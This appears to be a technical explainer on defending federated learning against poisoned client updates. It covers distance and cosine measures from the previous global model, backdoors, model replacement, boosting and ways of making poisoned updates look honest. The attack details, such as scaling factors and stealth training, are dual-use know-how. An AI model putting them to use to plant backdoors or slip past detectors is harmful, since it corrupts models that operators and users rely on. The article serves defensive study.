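# Detecting poisoned federated-learning updates by their distance from the previous global model

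## Federated learning and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to these parties, called clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change, and the server averages the changes into a new model. According to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning for next-word prediction, Apple's Siri for speech recognition, and the bank WeBank for credit-risk prediction.

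The server must largely trust the changes that clients return. An attacker who controls a client can poison the model by sending back a change that damages it or plants hidden behaviour in it. Some defences try to detect poisoned changes by measuring how far, and in which direction, each change moves the model from the version the server last sent out.

### One training round

The name "federated learning" and its standard averaging rule both come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. At the start of a round the server holds a model G, picks n clients and sends each of them a copy. G is in effect a long list of numbers, the model's weights; ResNet-18, an image-recognition network common in this research, has about eleven million. Client i starts from G and makes one or more passes over its own data, adjusting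 the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors. It ends with a local model Lᵢ. The client's update is the difference between the two, weight by weight:

δᵢ = Lᵢ − G

The server then adds the average update to the model it sent out:

G′ = G + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

G′ replaces G in the next round. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. G is the previous global model, and every δᵢ in the round is measured from it. Since each Lᵢ equals G + δᵢ, averaging the updates and averaging the local models give the same G′.

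McMahan and colleagues originally weighted each client in proportion to its number of training examples. The equal weights above are the usual choice where attackers may be present. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) point out in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* that a malicious client could otherwise gain influence by claiming a large dataset. Some versions also multiply the average update by a server learning rate, which is 1 here.

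Averaging depends heavily on the shared starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks, each on its own sample of 600 images, and then averaged their weights. When the networks had started from different random weights, the averaged model performed badly. When they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. The shared starting point also helps a defender, because all the updates in a round have the same origin and can be compared by length and direction.

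Averaging also shrinks each update, to a tenth of its length in a round with ten clients. Attackers therefore often scale up a poisoned update before sending it, a step known as boosting.

### Why honest updates differ

Honest clients do not all send back similar updates, because the data on a phone reflect one user's habits and some users produce far more data than others. Such data are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and the condition is called data heterogeneity. To test FedAvg on such data, McMahan and colleagues sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 blocks and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients saw only two of the ten digits. Training still worked, but more slowly. With one choice of settings, a network took 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on shuffled data and 229 rounds on the sorted data.

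Two honest clients will move the weights in different directions if one has seen only threes and eights and the other has ones and sevens. Krauß and Dmitrienko distinguish two cases. In the first, each client's data are lopsided in much the same way, and the honest local models end up at similar distances from G. In the second, which they call inter-client non-IID, the mixture varies between clients and some clients lack whole classes. They consider this case the most realistic and the hardest to defend against, and they criticise earlier defences for never having been tested on it. *GShield* (2025), which proposes a defence for non-IID settings, also notes that heterogeneous data give honest updates a high variance. An honest client with rare data can then look much like an attacker.

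### Kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks are untargeted, meaning they lower the model's accuracy on inputs of every kind. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a handwriting model that would reach 85% accuracy without an attack but reaches between 78% and 82% with one. They add that a loss of this size can go unnoticed for a long time because the operator has no benchmark to show that 85% was possible.

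A backdoor makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, and leaves its ordinary behaviour unchanged. In an example from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, an attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". Anyone who later puts the same mark on a picture of a green car can make the model call it a bird. The trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, such as a striped wall behind a car, so that nobody has to alter the input. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) describes a related attack with no general trigger, which made a model classify one chosen picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Researchers usually group such attacks with backdoors as "targeted"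 poisoning.

One method of attack is data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples and the client then trains on them as usual. For instance, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker can relabel every example of class y as class 9 − y. To plant a backdoor, the attacker pastes the trigger onto some training images and changes their labels to the desired answer.

In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or edits the weights directly. A crude method is to train a model honestly, then reverse the sign of every weight. Krauß and Dmitrienko tried this with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, training a model to sort small photographs into ten classes. Averaging only the honest clients' models gave 63.57% accuracy. When the malicious clients trained on randomly relabelled photographs, plain averaging over all 20 gave 57.03%. When they instead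 reversed the signs of their weights, accuracy was 10.00%, no better than guessing.

Data poisoning always results in an altered update, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats it as a special case of model poisoning. Model poisoning can also produce updates that no training data could. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. Training data can't produce any other slope, but an attacker who writes the update by hand can enter any number. To do so, the attacker must break into the client's device rather than just feed it bad data.

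### What the server can and cannot see

According to the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the server can inspect each client's update unless secure aggregation (cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the updates) hides it. The server has no access to the clients' training or test data. It therefore knows G and, without secure aggregation, every δᵢ, so it can rebuild each local model Lᵢ and run it, but it cannot watch the training.

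The server can learn little from running a local model without suitable test data, which it usually lacks. Clients joined on the understanding that their data would stay with them, and public substitutes may be poor. McMahan and colleagues observed, for example, that the language of text messages is very different from that of Wikipedia. This rules out many defences that work elsewhere. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, existing defences against backdoors required careful examination of the training data, a clean sample resembling it, or full control of the training process, and a federated server may be unable to meet any of these requirements.

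Bhagoji and colleagues consider a server with a validation set, which could test G + δᵢ and reject client i if that model did much worse than one built from all the other updates. They note that standard federated learning includes no such check, and that the threshold is hard to set. A loose threshold misses attacks, while a strict one rejects honest clients whose results differ through ordinary variation in data and training.

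Even a good test set may not help to detect a backdoor. In the main experiment of Krauß and Dmitrienko, the honest local models classified 57.58% of ordinary test images correctly on average, and the poisoned ones 57.84%. On images that contained the trigger, the poisoned models gave the attacker's chosen answer 85.13% of the time and the honest ones 4.56%, but only someone who already knows the trigger can measure this difference. Many defences examine the models' weights instead, because the server has them.

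### Accuracy, errors and the honest majority

Two measures describe an attack's effect on a model. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. Researchers can compute both because they planted the trigger. A clean model scores above zero on backdoor accuracy because it sometimes gives the attacker's answer by mistake; the unpoisoned G in the experiment above scored 1.90%. Krauß and Dmitrienko call a backdoor successful when its accuracy passes 60% in the global model. This threshold is a convention, and a rather forgiving one. With all 20 clients averaged and no defence, their basic attack reached 42.94% and counted as ineffective, although the model would still have given the attacker's answer on about two in five triggered images.

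Two further measures of the detector are its false positives (honest clients it flags as malicious) and its false negatives (malicious clients it lets through). Papers do not always use the terms this way. For a simple clustering defence, Krauß and Dmitrienko report 100% false positives, 81% false negatives and a correct verdict on 10% of the 20 clients. These figures are consistent only if "positive" means "accepted as honest", so the defence must have kept all nine malicious clients and rejected nine of the eleven honest ones. This made the backdoor more effective than it was under plain averaging with no filter, raising backdoor accuracy from 42.94% to 74.62%.

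Most defences also assume that more than half of the clients in each round are honest. Without some such assumption, the server cannot tell which of two differing groups of updates is normal. In a round with 20 clients, the assumption allows at most nine malicious ones, and experimenters often work near this limit to test the worst case. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of the four from Google, object that these proportions are far higher than in practice. Papers on attacks commonly assume that the attacker controls up to 25% of clients, which would mean 250 million devices for Gboard, with its installed base of about a billion. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for at most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning.

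If they are right, an honest majority is almost certain in large federations of phones, and false positives become the bigger worry. When a round draws 50 clients at random from a population that is 0.1% malicious, the chance of including a malicious client is about 5%. In the remaining 95% of rounds, every client that a detector rejects is honest. Small federations of hospitals or banks, by contrast, have at most about a hundred members, and all of them usually take part in every round, so a single malicious member would be present each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a malicious member is unlikely in these federations, since members are bound by contract and run professionally managed software.

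### The question for a distance test

A server can defend against poisoned updates in several ways. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a set bound to that bound and still includes it in the average. Filtering removes updates that look abnormal before the server averages the rest. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, such as the median of each weight.

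Clipping by length, and any filter based on length or direction, rest on the expectation that poisoned models lie apart from honest ones. Krauß and Dmitrienko reason that the average settles among the honest local models because they are the majority, so a malicious model must be noticeably different from them to pull the average away. Data heterogeneity makes this difference harder to detect because it scatters the honest models too, and an attacker who knows what the server measures has a strong incentive to stay close to them. Detecting an attack from the weights therefore depends on whether poisoned updates lie measurably farther from G than honest ones, or in a different direction.

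## Measuring distance from the previous global model

Researchers measure the distance between a client's local model L and the previous global model G in several ways, and they use "cosine" for at least four different quantities. These measures can give conflicting results for the same update. Most start from the update δ = L − G, and the server can compute them for the whole model or for one layer at a time.

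### Measures of size

Suppose a toy model has four weights. The server sends out G = (40, 40, 70, 0) and a client returns L = (42, 39, 70, 2), so δ = L − G = (2, −1, 0, 2). In general, δ has entries x₁, x₂, …, x_d, one for each of the model's d weights.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (norm), ‖δ‖ | √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) | √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3 |
| Manhattan length | sum of the entries, ignoring signs | 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 5 |
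| Largest change | largest entry, ignoring signs | 2 |
| Smallest non-zero change | smallest entry other than 0, ignoring signs | 1 |
| Number of increases | how many entries are above 0 | 2 |
| Variance of the local weights | average squared distance of L's entries from their mean | 584.2 |

Krauß and Dmitrienko use all of these measures except the Manhattan length, together with a cosine, in their multi-metric filter MESAS. The variance differs from the others because they compute it from L, not δ. In the example, G alone has a variance of 618.75, so most of the client's variance comes from the model it received.

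The measures capture different features of an update. The updates (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) both have a Euclidean length of 3, but their Manhattan lengths are 3 and 6, and their largest changes are 3 and 1.5. Reversing the signs of the example update gives (−2, 1, 0, −2), which has the same lengths but one increase instead of two. Boosting an update tenfold multiplies both lengths and the largest and smallest changes by ten but doesn't change the number of increases.

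Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, argue that Euclidean length separates updates poorly in models with millions of weights. They rely on a theorem about random points in d dimensions. If the spread of the points' distances from the origin shrinks relative to the average distance as d grows, then the gap between the farthest and nearest distances becomes negligible compared with the nearest distance. They then prove that this gap grows faster for Manhattan length than for Euclidean length, by a factor of √d, and conclude that Manhattan length separates updates better.

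That last step is weaker than it looks. When a change is spread over all the weights, the Manhattan lengths are also larger by a factor of about √d, so the relative gap, which the theorem concerns, shrinks equally fast for Manhattan and Euclidean lengths. The theorem's condition also fails if poisoned updates are consistently longer than honest ones. For example, an update boosted tenfold is ten times as long in any number of dimensions. A better reason to add the Manhattan length is that it distinguishes concentrated changes from spread-out ones.

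### Four quantities called "cosine"

The cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a·b means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Many papers use the cosine distance, 1 − cos(a, b), so that larger values mean greater disagreement. Defences differ in which two vectors they compare.

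| Vectors compared | Formula | Effect of doubling the client's update |
|---|---|---|
| Local model and global model | cos(L, G) | the angle roughly doubles, if the update is small |
| Update and a reference update r | cos(δ, r) | none |
| Updates of two clients | cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) | none |
| Update and global model | cos(δ, G) | none |

Huang and colleagues give the formula for cos(L, G) in full. The formula in Krauß and Dmitrienko's appendix is incomplete because it takes the cosine similarity of a single vector, the update δ = L − G, and cosine similarity needs two. The only reading that makes sense is cos(L, G). Their main text describes a cosine between the local models and the global model, and their figure shows the angle changing when an attacker scales the update. The formula could not mean cos(δ, G), because scaling δ doesn't change its angle with G.

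The newer *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) contains the same mix-up. It computes the cosine between a client's weights and the global model's weights, but describes it as capturing whether an update "aligns with the consensus". That description fits a comparison between δ and the other clients' updates.

A defence called FLTrust compares δ with a reference update. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the server holds a small trusted dataset, called the root dataset, and keeps the client updates that have a high cosine similarity to an update trained on that dataset. Some defences instead treat high similarity between clients' updates as suspicious. *STAR-FL* (2026) assumes that malicious clients pursue the same goal and therefore send unusually similar updates, and *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning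 of LLMs* (2026) describes a filter that discards an update if it is too closely aligned with the rest.

The cosine similarity between two clients also depends on whether the server compares their updates or their whole models. *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes the defence FLAME as using the cosine between local models. Suppose ‖G‖ = 100 and two clients send exactly opposite updates of length 2, both perpendicular to G. The cosine between the updates is −1, but the cosine between the local models is 0.9992, because G makes up nearly all of both. The Euclidean distance between two clients is the same either way, because Lᵢ − Lⱼ equals δᵢ − δⱼ.

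Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, compute cos(δ, G) on the last layer only and reject clients whose value is much higher than the others'. The cosine is positive when part of the update points along the existing weights and negative when part of it points against them. They expect the cosine of honest clients to fall during training because L gets closer to G. The formula doesn't support this reasoning, because dividing by ‖δ‖ removes the effect of the update's length. In their experiment the average cosine did rise sharply when an attack began, but this must be due to the direction of the updates.

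### Why the angle between models mostly measures size

The quantity cos(L, G) looks like a measure of direction, but for small updates it is largely another measure of length. To see this, split δ into a part along G and a part perpendicular to G, written δ⊥. The part along G has signed length p = δ·G / ‖G‖, and by Pythagoras ‖δ‖² = p² + ‖δ⊥‖². The local model L then extends ‖G‖ + p in the direction of G and ‖δ⊥‖ at right angles to it, so the angle θ between L and G satisfies

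tan θ = ‖δ⊥‖ / (‖G‖ + p)

If δ is much shorter than G, then p hardly affects the denominator, and the tangent of a small angle is nearly the angle itself, measured in radians. This gives

θ ≈ ‖δ⊥‖ / ‖G‖

With ‖G‖ = 100 and a perpendicular update of length 2, the angle is 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Doubling the update doubles the angle to 0.04 radians. The cosine distance is about θ²/2, so it rises fourfold, from 0.0002 to 0.0008. In the four-weight example, where ‖G‖ = 90, p = 0.44 and ‖δ⊥‖ = 2.97, the approximation gives 0.0330 radians and the exact angle is 0.0328.

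All clients in a round start from the same G, so ranking them by this angle is nearly the same as ranking them by ‖δ⊥‖. If p is also small compared with δ, the ranking is close to one by ‖δ‖. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) use the same approximation for ordinary, non-federated training in *Rotational Equilibrium*. They use the size of a training step relative to the weights to estimate the angle by which the step rotates them, and say this works well when the step is small and nearly perpendicular to the weights.

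A change purely along G affects the length of the update but not the angle. If a client multiplies every weight by 1.02, for example, the update has length 2 but the angle is zero. Comparing the two measures can therefore reveal a large change along G. Neither measure depends on the direction of δ⊥, so two clients can push the model in opposite directions perpendicular to G and have the same angle and length.

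The approximation fails for very large updates, such as those from the sign-reversal attack, where the angle between L and G is close to 180 degrees. But such an update is also about twice as long as G, so a length check would catch it too. Checking both ‖δ‖ and cos(L, G) therefore provides much less independent evidence than the two names suggest. To judge an update's direction separately from its size, the server has to compare δ with another update.

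### What to measure from

The previous global model is the simplest reference point. The server knows it exactly, every client started from it, and malicious clients in the current round cannot change it. But whether a distance of 3 is large or small depends on the model, the learning rate, the amount of local training and how far training has progressed, so the server still needs to know what distance is normal.

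A server could compare an update's distance from G with the length of the previous global step, the change from the last round's starting model to the current G. *XFED* (2026), an attack paper, describes this step as a summary of the honest clients' collective movement and uses it to estimate how far an update may stray before the server rejects it. The step's length depends on how far each client moves and how well the clients agree. If 20 clients send updates of length 2, the average has length 2 when the updates are identical, but only 2/√20, or about 0.45, when they are all perpendicular to one another. With very heterogeneous data, an honest update can therefore be several times longer than the last global step. The step may also come from a different set of clients, and earlier attacks may have affected it.

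The server can also measure how far each update lies from the other clients' updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's deviation as the distance between the expected average of the honest updates and the expected average of the malicious ones. This definition is useful for analysing attacks in theory, but a server cannot compute the distance without knowing which clients are honest, so it has to use a substitute, such as the average of all updates or, in *STAR-FL*, the centre of the cluster to which an update belongs.

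The choice of substitute matters. Suppose a model has one weight, eleven honest clients change it by +2, and nine malicious clients change it by −2:

- Measured from G, all 20 updates have length 2, so nothing separates them.
- Measured from the honest average, the honest updates are at distance 0 and the malicious ones at distance 4.
- Measured from the average of all 20, which is 0.2, the distances are 1.8 and 2.2.
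- Measured from the median of all 20, which is 2, the distances are again 0 and 4.

The honest clients in this example are uniform. When their data differ, an honest client with unusual data can send an update that is far from the median but no larger than any other client's.

A trusted update, as in FLTrust, doesn't require an honest majority because the server produces it from a root dataset it trusts, but the server must have such a dataset. Huang and colleagues add that the method cannot stop backdoors built on rare inputs, since the root dataset probably contains none of them.

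### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

Whichever of these reference points the server uses, distance between weights is only a rough guide to whether a client has changed what the model does. Two models with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, prove this for networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) extends this to networks with bias terms, the constants added in each layer, by also multiplying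 the first layer's biases by α.

A network with one hidden unit, an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 outputs 3 × 4 = 12 for an input of 1. Changing the weights to 6 and 2 moves the model a distance of √(3² + 2²), about 3.6, without changing the output. Changing only the outgoing weight, from 4 to 3, moves the model a shorter distance of 1 but lowers the output to 9.

Swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, also changes the weights without changing the function. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) gives this example. It also gives a theorem that if a model's output can change by at most K per unit of distance in weights, then two models a distance D apart differ in output by at most K × D on average. A short update therefore limits the change in behaviour, but K can be large, and an average over ordinary inputs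 may hide a big change on the few inputs that contain a trigger.

Honest clients that train briefly from the same G are unlikely to swap units or rescale whole layers, so these exact equivalences should rarely cause false alarms. Weight distance also matters when the server averages weights, even if the models behave identically. The models (3, 4) and (6, 2) behave identically, but their average, (4.5, 3), outputs 13.5 instead of 12. A client can therefore damage the global model by sending a local model that works well on its own.

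Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, tested how closely the two kinds of distance correspond in practice. They defined the distance between two models f and g by running both on the same N inputs:

distance(f, g)² ≈ average over the N inputs of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖²

They then trained an image classifier and compared this distance with the Euclidean distance between its weights. Early in training, a given change in weights generally changed the output more than it did later. The ratio of output change to weight change levelled off at about the time the test error stopped improving. For most of training, larger weight changes between one pass over the data and the next tended to go with smaller changes in output. The distance from the starting weights tracked the change in output much better, although that relationship also shifted as training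 went on.

These training runs had no attackers, so they don't show how well distance detects poisoning. They do suggest that a fixed limit on ‖δ‖ permits different amounts of behavioural change at different stages of training. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) likewise cautions that the Euclidean distance between two networks' weights need not be related to how similarly the networks behave.

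A server with suitable inputs could directly measure how far an updated model's outputs are from those of the previous global model. Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate this distance to within a few percent. The examples need no labels, but if none contains a backdoor's trigger, the measurement would miss the backdoor, as an ordinary test set does.

### Normalisation layers and low-rank adapters

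Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring the signals passing through them to a standard mean and spread. If such a layer directly follows a set of weights, it cancels the effect of doubling them, without any compensating change in the next layer. Kosson and colleagues explain that only the direction of these weights matters and that the length of a change does not measure how much the function changes. A perpendicular step of length 2 turns a weight vector of length 100 by 0.02 radians, but it turns a vector of length 10 by about 0.2 radians.

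For weights whose scale is cancelled by normalisation, the angle between old and new values is the better measure of an update's size, provided the server computes it over the right group of weights. Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's signal using a batch of examples, cancels the scale of each unit's incoming weights separately, while layer normalisation cancels only the scale of a whole layer. If the server computes a single angle for the entire model, the groups with the longest weight vectors dominate it. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, influences their length and therefore how far each update turns them.

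Batch normalisation also stores a running mean and variance of the signals each unit has received, which are computed from the data instead of trained like weights. *Why Batch Normalization Damage Federated Learning on Non-IID Data?* (2023) notes that these statistics make up a tiny part of a model. ResNet-18 has 9,600 of them and roughly eleven million weights. But they are on a different scale from the weights, and Euclidean length squares every entry, so a single running variance that changes by 5 would contribute more to the distance than an entire weight update of length 2.

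Leaving these statistics out of δ creates a different problem. *Overcoming the Challenges of Batch Normalization in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that clients can send false means and variances and that plain averaging offers no protection. An attacker can therefore use unchecked statistics to disrupt the model. The statistics can also help detect an attack. Xu and colleagues studied backdoors whose triggers are images unrelated to the main task, such as handwritten digits given to a model that classifies photographs of objects and animals. These images shifted the running statistics even when the attacker kept the poisoned model's weights close to those of an honestly trained one. Their defence therefore compares clients on the first batch-normalisation layer, where they expect the largest difference.

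Low-rank adapters also complicate the measurement. To adapt a large model with fewer trainable parameters, a client leaves a big weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product BA is added to W. Doubling B and halving A leaves the product unchanged, so the distance between two clients' adapters can be large even when their models are identical. The server can avoid this by comparing the products BA, if the clients' matrices have matching shapes.

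*Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) addresses federations in which clients' weights may differ in shape, so the server cannot simply subtract one client's weights from another's. Its method scores each client by the singular values of A, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. The score combines how evenly the stretching is spread with the share that falls on the few strongest directions. It can be compared across clients with different architectures, but it is not a distance from G. Singular values also do not show which directions A stretches, so two adapters can have the same values and still change the model in different ways.

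## How far poisoned and honest updates move

A server can detect poisoning from the size of an update only if most honest updates fall below some bound and most poisoned ones fall above it. Whether such a bound exists depends largely on whether the attacker has to boost, or scale up, its updates. An attacker with one client in the round usually has to, but one with nearly half the clients does not and can send updates no larger than honest ones.

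### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced an attack called model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model X, starting from G, and then works out which update would make the server's averaging produce exactly X. Suppose one of the n clients in a round is malicious. If δₐ is its update and S is the sum of the other n − 1 updates, the server computes

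G′ = G + (δₐ + S) / n

Setting G′ equal to X and solving for the attacker's update gives

δₐ = n(X − G) − S

The attacker doesn't know S. But honest updates point in different directions, and as the global model converges they increasingly cancel one another, so the attacker treats S as zero and sends

δₐ ≈ n(X − G)

If there are 20 clients and X is a distance of 2 from G, this update has length 40. An honest client whose local model is also a distance of 2 from G sends an update of length 2.

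*Attack of the Tails* (2020) justifies the same step by assuming that every honest client returns almost exactly the model it received. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume only that the honest updates cancel, and say that each honest model may still be far from G. The server ends the round at X + S/n. If the 19 honest clients send perpendicular updates of length 2, S/n has length √19 × 2/20, or about 0.44, and the new model is close to X. If all 19 send the same update, S/n has length 1.9, and the new model is almost as far from X as G is. Disagreement among honest clients therefore helps the attacker. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that honest updates did not cancel in its experiments, so it multiplied the poisoned update by an adjustable factor between 1 and n. The attacker needed a larger factor when the clients' data were more alike.

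The scaling factor also depends on how the server weights its clients. If it weights them by number of examples, *Attack of the Tails* gives the factor as the round's total number of examples divided by the attacker's. An attacker credited with a twentieth of the examples must multiply its update by 20, and one credited with a quarter must multiply it by 4.

Several malicious clients can share the work. When a round included more than one, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had them divide the update so that the parts added up to a single replacement. In a round with 20 clients and ‖X − G‖ = 2, each malicious client would send the following:

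| Malicious clients | Factor for each | Length of each update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |

Even without boosting, nine malicious clients move the model 9/20 of the way from G to X. Boosting is therefore much less necessary in experiments with this proportion of attackers than for a lone attacker.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. One malicious client in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without reducing main-task accuracy, and the backdoor then faded gradually. Data poisoning without boosting the update failed in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, those who boosted their updates needed 1% of the clients to reach the backdoor accuracy that data poisoning reached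 with 20%.

The attacker's update in this experiment must have been very long, because the server divided the sum of the ten updates by 100, the size of the whole federation, so the attacker had to multiply by 100 instead of ten. The attacker tried to keep X close to G by lowering its learning rate, which started at 0.05 and fell tenfold every two passes over six passes through its data. Honest clients made two passes at 0.1. The rates summed over all passes are about 0.11 for the attacker and 0.2 for an honest client. If each batch of examples produced corrections of similar size, the attacker's update was about half as long as an honest one before boosting and more than 50 times as long afterwards.

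Attackers can also boost by less than the full factor. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, this does not replace G completely but still gives good backdoor accuracy. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling the weights of poisoned models by 5 and by 10 made the attack succeed only slightly more often and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who succeeds without boosting may therefore have little reason to accept the added risk of detection. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds, which requires no special access to the system. It adds that a backdoor from a single client may fade between rounds.

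### Boosted updates that are not long

Boosting multiplies the attacker's trained update, so the result is unusually long only if the original was long enough. In the attack by Bhagoji and colleagues that made the global model classify a sandal as a sneaker, the original update was probably too short. They trained a three-layer network on pictures of clothing with ten clients, one of them malicious. Each round, the attacker ran five training steps on the sandal alone and multiplied the resulting update by ten. The global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 63% confidence in the second round, 93% in the third and 99% in the fourth.

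Even after boosting, this update was much sparser than an honest one (it left far more weights almost unchanged), and its changes covered a smaller range. This is probably because it came from less training. An honest client went through about 6,000 pictures five times, which takes far more than five steps. A sparse update with a small range probably doesn't move far from G, although Bhagoji and colleagues measured distances between clients' updates, not distances from G.

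The malicious update also moved steadily closer to the honest updates over the rounds, while the distances among the honest ones stayed roughly constant. This would happen if the malicious update were getting shorter. For example, two perpendicular honest updates of length 2 are √8, or about 2.8, apart, but an update of length zero is only 2 from each. A server would miss such an attacker if it rejected only long updates, but might catch it by also checking for unusually short ones.

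Bhagoji and colleagues then made the attack less conspicuous. The attacker also trained on its ordinary data, boosted only the sandal part of the training, and penalized differences from the previous round's average honest update. The spread of its weight changes then resembled an honest client's. When the attacker alternated between training on the sandal and training to look normal, the distances between its updates and the others overlapped throughout with the distances between honest clients' updates.

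Bhagoji and colleagues also found that the attacker needed less boosting, or none, when the server did not take a plain average. Krum keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours and doesn't divide it by the number of clients, so a boosting factor of 2 was enough, and Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. When the server took the median of each weight, an attacker who did not boost at all achieved about 90% confidence in the wrong answer in 11 of 14 rounds. An attacker therefore has less reason to send a long update to a server that uses one of these rules.

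Under plain averaging, by contrast, a lone attacker failed without boosting its update. Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 copies of the mislabelled sandal to the malicious client's training data, and the global model still classified the sandal correctly.

### Poisoning without boosting

When attackers control many of the clients, poisoned updates can survive averaging without being lengthened. Krauß and Dmitrienko tested this case with nine malicious clients out of 20. In the default set-up, all 20 clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in every round. Each had 2,560 images, 256 from each class, so their data differed minimally. After the global model had gone through 50 honest rounds, the malicious clients put a small coloured square in the upper left corner of a tenth of their images and changed those images' labels.

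Krauß and Dmitrienko say that this backdoor was not visible in the Euclidean length of the updates. They cite as evidence that clipping lowered backdoor accuracy only from 42.94% to 42.81%. They also ran five other backdoor attacks without adapting them to any defence. For each attack, the table gives the measure in which they say it was visible, if they name one, and the effect of clipping.

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Where it showed | Backdoor accuracy without defence | With clipping |
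|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel trigger | added a coloured square and changed the label | not in Euclidean length | 42.94% | 42.81% |
| Clean-label | added the square only to images already in the target class | Euclidean length and cosine | 38.92% | 38.91% |
| Semantic | used striped walls behind cars as the trigger | largest change to one weight | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Label flip | relabelled every image of one class | extreme changes in the last layer | 49.20% | 48.40% |
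| Edge case | labelled one airline's planes as trucks | not named | 6.63% | 6.63% |
| Pervasive | blended a noise pattern into whole images | not named | 3.58% | 3.17% |

Some of these attacks barely worked, so failing to detect them would have mattered little. The pervasive backdoor's accuracy averaged 97.28% in the malicious clients' own models, but nearly all of the effect disappeared when the server averaged those models with the honest ones. Some backdoors also required more poisoned data. For the clean-label attack, the attackers altered half of the eligible data because altering the default tenth gave a backdoor accuracy of only 11.85%.

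The clipping results are weaker evidence about length than they first appear, because the clipping bound may have been loose. Clipping also had almost no effect on the clean-label attack, even though that attack's updates differed from honest ones in Euclidean length. Either a loose bound or unusually short poisoned updates could explain this. The sign-reversal attack suggests a loose bound, because its updates are so long that clipping them to about the length of an honest update should have removed most of the damage, yet accuracy stayed at 10.00%. Krauß and Dmitrienko's list of settings includes the amount of noise they used in a related defence but no clipping bound.

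Other results from the same experiments do support their claim. In one variant, the attackers trained an honest model to learn how far honest updates move, then scaled their poisoned updates to about the average honest length. Backdoor accuracy rose from 42.94% to 51.15%, and with three times as many poisoned images, from 61.96% to 75.81%. If this scaling strengthened the backdoor, the poisoned updates must have been shorter than the honest average beforehand.

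Krum's selections fit this explanation. It selected a poisoned model with 83.53% backdoor accuracy before scaling, and a model with 3.98%, which must have been honest, after scaling. Short updates tend to lie closer to all the others, so lengthening the poisoned ones would make Krum less likely to select them. Krauß and Dmitrienko do not report the lengths, and they caution that Krum's scores in the default test barely separated the two groups. But both results suggest that a server rejecting long updates would have removed honest clients first.

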